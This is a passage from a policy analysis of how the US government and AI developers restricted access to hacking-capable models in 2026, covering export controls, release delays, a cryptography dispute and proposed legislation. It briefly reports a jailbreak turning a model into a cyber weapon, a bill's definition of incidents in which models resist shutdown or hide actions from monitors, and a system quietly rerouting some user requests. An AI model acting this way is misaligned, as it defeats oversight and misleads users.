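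Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible, but its reach depends on what the government says Anthropic was exporting. If it is the model's weights, the regulations fit well, but customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government could instead say that the exports are dangerous answers, such as working exploits, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. To justify a ban on all foreign use on that basis, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters can't stop those answers. The broadest reading treats any use of the model from abroad as an export. But export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives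 passed a bill to extend it to such use, which suggests that the law does not already cover it.

The two sides also disagree about what went wrong. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government knew about before the release and which were also present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

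If Sacks is right, Anthropic kept selling a model after a credible warning, and the government had few other ways to act within days. But if Anthropic is right, the government punished one company for a weakness that its rivals' models also had. The administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities, which seems inconsistent with treating like cases alike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made things worse by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

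Rozenshtein objects mainly to the procedure. He describes the letter as "standardless" and based on contested facts, and thinks Congress needs to write standards and a defined process if the federal government intends to switch models on and off. Security leaders also objected, in their own letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook.

Access came back in stages, but a customer could reasonably conclude that any tool relying on a single company's model might suddenly stop working.

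### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI was working with the government towards a general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* groups these events with the shutdown of Anthropic's models.

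A 12-day delay does little harm to most defenders and could do some good when the model can write exploits. But critics are worried because officials had a say over the release before there was a framework for it. The agencies' deadline for writing one was more than three weeks away when the delay ended.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

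It is also unclear who the trusted partners are and who picks them. Under the executive order, the developer and the government choose them together. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. That could mean officials picked the names, approved OpenAI's choices, or only received a list. Anthropic chose its own Glasswing partners in April. A regional bank that wants early access to the next model has no published criteria to meet and may not know whether to write to the developer or the government.

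In Conner's extreme hypothetical, this secrecy could let the administration name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, leave out its Democratic counterpart, and tell nobody. He gives no evidence that this has happened. A more likely problem is that one security vendor could get a model weeks before its competitor without anyone outside knowing why. Publishing the partners' names and the reasons for choosing them would do much to settle either suspicion.

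### Is it a licence in practice?

Under de facto licensing, developers must in practice get government approval, although no law requires it. Conner argues that the steps together amount to such a system, though no single one created it. His argument depends on four premises, some better supported by evidence than others.

*The government can stop a model in practice.* On 12 June, Anthropic obeyed the government's letter within hours, whether or not a court would have upheld it.

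*Developers comply with requests because refusing can harm them.* If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic refused a request and then received an order. OpenAI received a request within two weeks of that and complied. The timing suggests that OpenAI feared the consequences of refusing, but it may have had other reasons. It may have thought a short preview was sensible, or wanted to protect its government contracts. Altman's message shows at least that the company would have preferred to launch openly.

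*Officials decide when the wait ends.* The report of approval on 8 July and Altman's remark about working with the government to reach general availability are good evidence of this for GPT-5.6, but they don't show that officials cleared later releases in the same way.

Under the executive order, officials set a classified threshold and help choose the early users. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how the threshold or the selection process works, or how often the government has used them.

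The White House says that it does not approve releases, and the disclaimer in Section 3 supports that claim for the order itself. Conner overstates his case when he calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the disclaimer, because it limits only what officials may do under Section 3 and doesn't stop them from using export law. For the same reason, the disclaimer gives developers little protection. A developer may still think it unwise to launch without asking, even though the White House can truthfully say that it has created no licence.

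The administration can also point to its accord with the industry, which six companies signed in September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. It relies on independent audits and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. None of these steps requires anyone to approve a release.

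Newer reporting suggests otherwise. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, compares the government's role to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is accurate, the White House's denial is very hard to believe. Even without this report, "de facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. Whether it describes the whole period since August depends on a document the public hasn't seen.

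An open licensing system might suit developers better. A company that applies for a licence usually knows the standard it must meet and can challenge a refusal. Under the present arrangement, a company may face the delay without either protection. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who called the order a step in the right direction but feared that the government could use so much discretion over criteria and partners to target particular companies. Conner, writing from the left, shares that fear. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, is also a critic. Several members of Congress have proposed bills that would define and limit the power.

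### The NSA's conflict of interest

The NSA helps defend American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, which requires flaws that nobody has fixed. Its director decides which models count as covered. The agency could gain from delaying other people's access to a strong model by an extra month, because defenders with the model would find and fix some of the flaws it uses.

Early access makes the problem worse, because an agency that has a model like Mythos Preview for 30 days could report the flaws it finds to the software makers or keep the most useful ones for itself. The executive order calls for "use" restrictions during those 30 days but doesn't specify them. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to the agencies' staff. The Treasury must also consult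 the NSA about the clearinghouse, which will find and confirm flaws before patches exist for them.

A flaw that a government keeps secret can leak and be used in attacks. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which attackers had built around a Windows exploit leaked from the NSA, disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

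The NSA's defenders can reply that people who attack systems for a living are the best judges of what a model adds to an attack. A civilian agency could make the final decision using the NSA's test results, which would keep most of that expertise while removing some of the conflict. The order instead has the NSA's director decide after hearing from the civilians.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

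The newest disagreement is about what a company may do with its own models before anyone else can use them. It concerns public-key cryptography, the mathematics that lets two computers communicate securely without prior contact. Web connections and online payments depend on it. The most widely used schemes, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, are safe only as long as nobody can solve certain mathematical problems quickly. Post-quantum cryptography is a newer group of schemes based on different problems and meant to withstand quantum computers.

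A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption scheme is much harder to repair than the missing check in the clinics' booking software, because every affected system has to move to another scheme instead of installing a single patch. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them later, once they learn of a weakness. The case for delaying attackers is therefore stronger than it is for an ordinary flaw.

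According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been in private talks since the summer with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. The companies said they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites anonymous sources in The New York Times who said the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request.

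*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, traces how rumours that spread in late November became mixed up with a separate set of Anthropic papers on a family of post-quantum schemes. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's work, posted a hash of one paper's title on 29 November, and somebody worked out the title by the next morning. Anthropic published the papers that evening. The results posed no practical threat to systems in use, and one critic, Elliot Glazer, blamed the weeks of secrecy for needless panic.

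The undisclosed findings were more serious. On 2 December the NSA advised everyone who runs national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, and said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the warning and a reaction from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. But officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

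The advisory is some evidence against the suspicion that the NSA puts espionage first, because an agency that wanted to keep reading other people's messages would have little reason to urge stronger encryption. But the reported request would have left future discoveries with a small group in close touch with the NSA, which is what a spy agency would want.

The main argument for a pause is that it would prevent the companies from developing methods that could then be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. The companies secure and police themselves, so the government has to trust their defences.

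Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, thinks a pause is the wrong remedy. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about publishing discoveries, particularly when the people who run affected systems need time to respond, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She also welcomes closer work between the companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She doesn't believe that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so she expects adversaries to find similar results whether or not Americans stop looking. Cryptographers trust a scheme because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument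 doesn't depend on that interest.

The two positions rest on different guesses about how an adversary would get the method. If an adversary would have to steal it from an American company, a pause helps, though better security at the company might help as much. If the adversary's own researchers and models are only months behind, a pause deprives defenders of their early warning and gains them almost nothing. Outsiders can't judge which guess is closer to the truth, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

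On 5 December Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement with OpenAI that cites Goldwasser and closely follows her distinction. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum schemes by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

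They defended testing unreleased models for these abilities, repeated Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, and did not announce a pause. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, said this appeared to confirm that the tests were continuing. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused.

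If Anthropic and OpenAI did refuse the central part of the request, and the government accepts the refusal, Conner's second premise looks weaker, because two companies will have refused the NSA something it cared about without being punished. In June, Anthropic's reported refusal led to export controls.

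## Published rules for access, with reasons and appeal

Some people accept that AI models capable of hacking need restrictions but object to how Anthropic and the Trump administration have imposed them. They think neither a company nor an official should have private discretion over who gets access. They want the decision-maker to publish the rules beforehand, give reasons for each decision, and let someone else overturn it.

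Such rules could cover whether an applicant, such as the six-person testing firm, gets to use a model, and whether a developer may release a model or must withdraw it. Proposals often treat these decisions together, although a bug hunter whose application is rejected needs different protection from a developer with lawyers in Washington. So far, the proposals protect developers much more than they protect applicants.

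### Responsible Advanced Access

Responsible Advanced Access, a proposal from the Aspen Institute's technology programme, Aspen Digital, deals mainly with applicants. It argues that no developer knows all the software that runs telephone networks, power grids and factories, so a developer that chooses users on its own will overlook whole industries. A company left out can't tell whether the developer thought it risky, thought it irrelevant, or just didn't know anyone there. It may also lose customers if its competitor got access.

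The authors want a public framework that answers five questions:

1. **Who is eligible?** Organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology puts them in a good position to find important flaws. Applicants should be able to see the criteria and how to apply.
2. **What do participants owe?** They must handle the model securely, test in a structured way, share lessons promptly, and coordinate with others in their industry.
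3. **How is access phased?** Some organisations start early, so that they can sort their findings and begin repairs before the capability spreads.
4. **Who coordinates?** Existing bodies could do it, such as the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the US president, or the coordinating councils that individual industries run.
5. **Who sets and enforces the rules?** The authors list what the rules should contain, including terms of use, thresholds for misuse and fixed consequences, but they don't name an enforcer.

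All four authors work at Comcast, the American cable and internet company, which has an interest in the outcome because its networks would easily meet the test in the first answer. One author has led a working group at NSTAC, and two hold posts on committees of the communications industry's council, so they are proposing that bodies they already sit on coordinate access. They may still be right that a network operator knows better than Anthropic which routers matter. But the company that sells booking software to 300 clinics has nobody on such a council, and it might do no better under this proposal than it did with Glasswing's short list.

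The paper argues that the scheme needs no heavy regulation or new licences, because the government already has the power to bring people together and lacks only a repeatable process. That seems optimistic, since an advisory committee can recommend that Anthropic admit a regional bank but can't require it to. The five questions also don't cover what happens to an applicant who is refused.

The authors point out that operators who find flaws faster have to pay for repairs sooner, and that developers have to pay for closer oversight. They regard the repairs and oversight as a public service and suggest that governments help with legal protection and sometimes money.

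### How far the comparison with disclosure goes

The proposal rests on an analogy with coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In the early years, researchers sometimes published flaws as soon as they found them, some companies denied that the flaws existed, and others treated the researchers as criminals. CERT/CC opened in the late 1980s, similar teams followed, and they developed practices that later became an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147. The rules were public, but the details of a flaw stayed private until there was a patch. Legal protection for honest researchers and a market in bug bounties came afterwards.

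The separation between a public process and private details carries over well, because Anthropic can publish what a testing firm must prove without helping anyone break into a clinic. A neutral coordinator carries over too. CERT/CC can step in when a researcher and a software maker stop talking, and a similar body could look at a disputed refusal of access.

But disclosure deals with one flaw at a time. In the clinics' case the flaw is a single missing check, so it is obvious who has to know about it, and the process ends when the clinics install the update. A dishonest participant could leak that one flaw. Access to a cyber-capable model has no natural end and covers any software the user points it at, so someone dishonest can keep finding flaws that nobody else knows about for as long as the account stays open. Access rules therefore need identity checks, limits on use and end dates, which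 disclosure mostly does without.

The researcher who found the missing check also has some power over the booking company, because she can publish the flaw if it ignores her. CERT/CC has made this pressure routine by normally publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. An applicant whom Anthropic ignores has no similar power over Anthropic. The Comcast paper says that disclosure rules sped up security work instead of slowing it. That is plausible, but some of the speed probably came from the deadline, and the paper's proposed scheme has no equivalent.

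### Access that is limited and expires

In her article for RUSI, Hurel considers "trusted partner" and "preview access" to be political designations used in place of technical ones. She wants shared access levels, so that a given level means the same thing at Anthropic, OpenAI and a government agency. RUSI has been developing a matrix that matches levels of access for outside evaluators to the risks and the security controls each level needs.

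She would then apply old principles of information security, such as least privilege, which means giving people no more access than their job requires. For the testing firm, this could mean access to exploit-writing for one named client's systems during the three weeks of the test, instead of a standing membership. Hurel herself applies the principles to the US government's early look at new models. She asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or just the period both sides could agree on, whether officials may use the model only for the assessment, and whether their access can be revoked. Executive Order 14409 does not settle any of these questions.

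Hurel also wants published criteria for what triggers a government review and what earns the "trusted" label. She thinks they would protect developers. Each developer now negotiates with the government alone, and one that the Pentagon has just called a supply-chain risk would find it hard to refuse anything. If the same standard applied to every developer, an official who wanted more from one of them would have to explain the exception.

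Hurel accepts the objection that standards take too long. ISO/IEC 29147 first appeared in 2014, about 25 years after CERT/CC opened, while Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within 12 months. Hurel therefore proposes working in phases, starting with minimum disclosure rules, a shared vocabulary and published triggers, and adding formal standards later. The early steps look feasible, since Anthropic published detailed criteria for its three tiers six months after announcing Glasswing, without waiting for a standards committee. Getting competitors and governments to accept the same criteria will be harder.

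### Public thresholds, secret tests

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to US export rules as an example of how to publish a threshold while keeping the tests secret. Officials published the encryption key length or chip performance above which controls applied, and kept their methods of assessment classified. A company could measure its own product and know whether the controls applied to it. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the test secret.

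De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable. She would judge the unpublished federal framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?
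4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

Companies can game a published threshold. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, Nvidia designed a version for China, the A800, that moved data just slowly enough to stay under the limit. AI laws often base their thresholds on the amount of computing used to train a model, typically 10²⁶ operations in American proposals and 10²⁵ in the EU. De Mooy notes that a developer can arrange its training to stay below the threshold, use better algorithms to get more from the same computing, or improve the model cheaply after training.

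She would use the published figure only as a screen, to tell developers that they may face a review. The decision would then depend on tests of dangerous abilities and on checks of later changes to the model, how many people it reaches, and whether its weights are open. This answers most of the objection, because a model kept under the figure could still fall into a published category of ability. People would still argue over borderline models, but they would argue at least as much under a secret threshold, and outsiders couldn't follow the argument.

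De Mooy would set a maximum period for review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. Each review would end in one of a few outcomes, such as release with conditions or a delay of fixed length, with a written rationale. This provides the deadline that disclosure needs. Approving applications for access by default would be dangerous, since a firm with forged certificates could get exploit-writing abilities because a reviewer missed the deadline. Those applications could instead go to a second reviewer when the deadline passes.

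About 100 organisations had early access through the government's process by August, according to De Mooy, and nobody had published how they qualified. She calls this industrial policy without accountability and expects researchers and smaller firms to lose out because they can't negotiate access. She wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. Under her proposal, an agency that failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would force lawmakers to decide whether to renew the programme.

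### From principles to legislation

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress has to act, because companies can rewrite their own rules and a president can revoke an order. It reports that the June shutdown ended on 1 July, when Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, 19 days after the Commerce Department's letter. According to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 stayed available only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so another developer can't tell what it would need to do to have its own model restored.

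The article recommends separating the people who test models from those who restrict them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would evaluate models. The Commerce Department's export-control office could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, and the cybersecurity agency CISA would supply data on threats. This would remove much of the NSA's conflict of interest. But CAISI is underfunded and lacks a confirmed director. Developers also share information with it voluntarily and might stop if that information could lead to a ban, so the article proposes review thresholds that don't depend on voluntary disclosures.

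The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override it. The override would probably matter least. Under *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law. A president defending his own order would veto that law, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to overcome the veto. A court can rule for a single company without any such majority.

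**The Great American AI Act.** Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released this 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main rules for advanced models, which cover transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and checks by independent verifiers. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would also write CAISI into law and have it evaluate models and draft voluntary standards.

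The draft bill's definition of catastrophic risk included a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not with cyber weapons, an odd omission for a bill written in the year of Mythos. A cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight. The definition would therefore not have covered an attack that a thief launched himself using an exploit he got from a model.

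The sponsors split the draft into separate bills to suit the House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bills sent to the Science Committee had cleared it, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

**The FRONTIER Act.** Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk, which now means a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

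Such rules can entrench large companies, which can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones. The bill therefore places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it. A developer that also has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years must publish a plan for managing severe risks and pay for a yearly audit. One with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier.

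The Act's computing threshold is a weakness because the Under Secretary of Commerce, who would administer the law, may raise the threshold by regulation but cannot lower it. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to train a capable hacking model with less computing. The Under Secretary could foresee such a model and still be unable to bring it under the Act.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model and cut off its users. The government could order them to act only after determining that an incident had occurred. Incidents include a model that resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or pursues goals nobody intended, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least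 $100 million of damage. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the bill more broadly, as a way to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill is aimed more at unintended model behaviour than at deliberate misuse by people.

The table compares the emergency powers in the two bills with those the Atlantic Council article recommends.

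| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may act** | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Export-control office, on CAISI's written finding |
| **Ground** | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred | Broad, ongoing harm |
| **Expiry** | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding | None | 30 days, renewable on new evidence |
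| **Developer's challenge** | Hearing and decision within 30 days of applying; court review of final orders | Petition within 48 hours, answer within 5 days; court review | Appeal under published criteria |
| **Notice to Congress** | Within 3 days | Report, with no deadline | Within 48 hours |

The "ongoing harm" standard in the last column looks too strict. If a researcher demonstrates a dangerous jailbreak, the government would want to act before it hurts anybody.

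### The June shutdown under the new bills

The FRONTIER Act would have improved Anthropic's position in June, when the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the Commerce Department's letter. Under the bill, the Secretary would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would have had to include its preliminary basis and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic could have applied at once to have it lifted and received an answer within 14 days. If Anthropic had applied for a hearing, the Secretary would have had to produce all the information he relied on and show that the evidence was adequate.

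But the Secretary only has to publish final orders, and a court can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order can last 45 days, so the 19-day shutdown could have ended before any judge or member of the public saw the reasons for it.

The Secretary could also have barred the same people, because the bill lets an order apply to "categories of persons". Anthropic's main defence, that other public models could find the same flaws, would probably have failed. The bill excludes risks from information that people can get elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic would have done better to argue that a few minor vulnerabilities don't threaten 50 lives or $1 billion of property.

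The bill makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official acted any other way. But officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to controlled technology, and using export law as they have before. The Center for American Progress proposes requiring safeguards whatever legal authority officials use.

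The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have applied in June, because a trusted partner had demonstrated a weakness and nobody had reported an attack. But it does help customers by requiring a developer that receives an order to tell its users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require this.

Neither bill does much for applicants whom developers turn down. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office mentions hearings and appeals only for developers. The six-person testing firm could read a published report on a model's intended uses and restrictions, but if Anthropic refused it access, the firm would have no right to reasons and nobody to appeal to.

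All of this is still proposed law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that by mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties and Lieu planned to push his own bill in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

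On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand, where the July text would have blocked them. Ten days later she had not yet published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

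### Appeals that involve secrets

A full explanation can reveal how the government knows something. If Anthropic told the testing firm in the earlier example that it was refusing access because the firm had secret foreign owners, those owners would guess that the NSA was reading their messages.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary black out sensitive parts of a published order if he describes and justifies each redaction. At a hearing, however, the developer gets everything the Secretary relied on. This helps the developer, but officials with intercepted messages might look for another legal route to avoid handing them over.

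American courts have found a compromise in foreign-investment cases. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. An access scheme could go a little further by giving the applicant an unclassified summary and having a reviewer with a security clearance, who had no part in the refusal, read the whole file. The applicant would still have to argue without seeing all the evidence, but someone other than the NSA would have checked it.

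Most refusals have nothing to do with secrets. If a tester's certificate has expired, Anthropic can simply say so.

### Private certifiers under public oversight

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, proposed a different way to avoid slow standard-setting in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would license private organisations to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Because the certifiers would be specialists, they could update their standards faster than an agency can write regulations. Developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the government would supervise the certifiers and could revoke their licences.

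The independent verifiers in the FRONTIER Act resemble Ball's certifiers. The Commerce Department would license them, and they could lose their licences if models they had verified proved inadequately protected, unless they had reported the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. Unlike Ball's proposal, the bill makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to the verifier. A verifier could be sued only over death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct.

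Such a verifier might have been useful in June. It would have had access to Anthropic's unredacted records at any time and a duty to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic and the administration could at least have consulted an outside assessment when they argued about the jailbreak. But the developer hires its own verifier, which has a reason to keep its client happy. The bill tries to limit this by requiring verifiers to disclose their funding and by having Congress's auditors report every year on the verifiers' independence.

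These schemes certify developers, but the same design could work for users. A licensed certifier could vet the testing firm once, and both Anthropic and OpenAI could accept the result. The firm would avoid repeated applications and could complain to the body that supervises the certifier. But a hostile firm that fooled one certifier could gain access from every developer that accepted the result.

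### European powers and international declarations

The European Union's AI Act already sets out what officials may demand from a developer. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to provide documents and information. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard first and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

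Hurel contrasts this with the classified threshold in the American order. A developer can look up what the AI Office may request and on what grounds. She adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is also their regulator, a problem CAISI would also face if its findings could trigger restrictions. The two articles cover only the government's own access to models and give European defenders no right to use one.

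International agreements are much less specific. France and Canada were among the six countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, together with ten companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Either agreement could eventually include shared access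 levels of the kind Hurel wants, but neither yet offers anything to an applicant who is refused access.

### Ten tests for an access scheme

The tests below combine the demands in these proposals and extend several from developers to applicants. They apply equally to company and government programmes.

1. **Published standards.** Can applicants and developers find out in advance what they must show, and what will count against them?
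2. **Small applicants.** Can a competent small firm or a person working alone meet the requirements at a cost they can afford?
3. **Limited grants.** Does each approval specify the model, the permitted work and an end date, and give no more access than the work needs?
4. **Deadlines.** Is there a time limit for each decision, and a stated consequence if the decision-maker misses it?
5. **Reasons.** Does a refused applicant or restricted developer learn in writing which standard it failed and how to put that right?
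6. **Appeal.** Can someone who took no part in the original decision reverse it?
7. **Expiry of restrictions.** Does an order against a model lapse unless officials justify it again with current evidence?
8. **Secret evidence.** If the decision-maker withholds part of its reasons, does an independent person with the right clearance see all of them?
9. **Public figures.** Does the scheme regularly publish how many applications and reviews it handled, how long they took and how they ended?
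10. **Consequences.** Does anything happen to a decision-maker who breaks the scheme's own rules?

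## Relying on competition, open models and stronger defences

An access scheme could pass all ten of those tests and still depend on somebody choosing the users. Some people would rather nobody chose, or at least don't want that choice to be the main protection. They would let the company that sells booking software to 300 clinics download a capable model immediately, run it on its own code and find the missing check, without showing anyone a certificate.

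The best argument for this approach is that much of the software people rely on comes from small firms and volunteers that no gatekeeper has heard of, and a vetting office will reach them late, if at all. Supporters argue that if attackers will get the tools anyway, these defenders should have them early, and public effort should go into making systems harder to break. The idea has powerful backers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter on 24 July calling for wider use of open-weight models, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*.

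Supporters tend to run several arguments together, but each has its own premises, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Gates concentrate power

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from a Washington foreign-policy think tank, argues on political grounds that restricting access to AI models does harm even if it keeps some attackers out. According to the essay, whoever controls access to a powerful general-purpose model gains power over everyone who needs it, and the restrictions of 2026 gave this control to a few companies and US agencies, which can use it for purposes besides safety. It also argues that the harm grows as people come to depend on the models.

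When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, its system passed requests that touched on risky subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. It did the same with requests about distillation (training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers), but without telling the user. AI researchers protested, and on 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Rivals could also use distillation to copy Fable cheaply, so Anthropic had a commercial reason for rerouting these requests as well as any safety reason.

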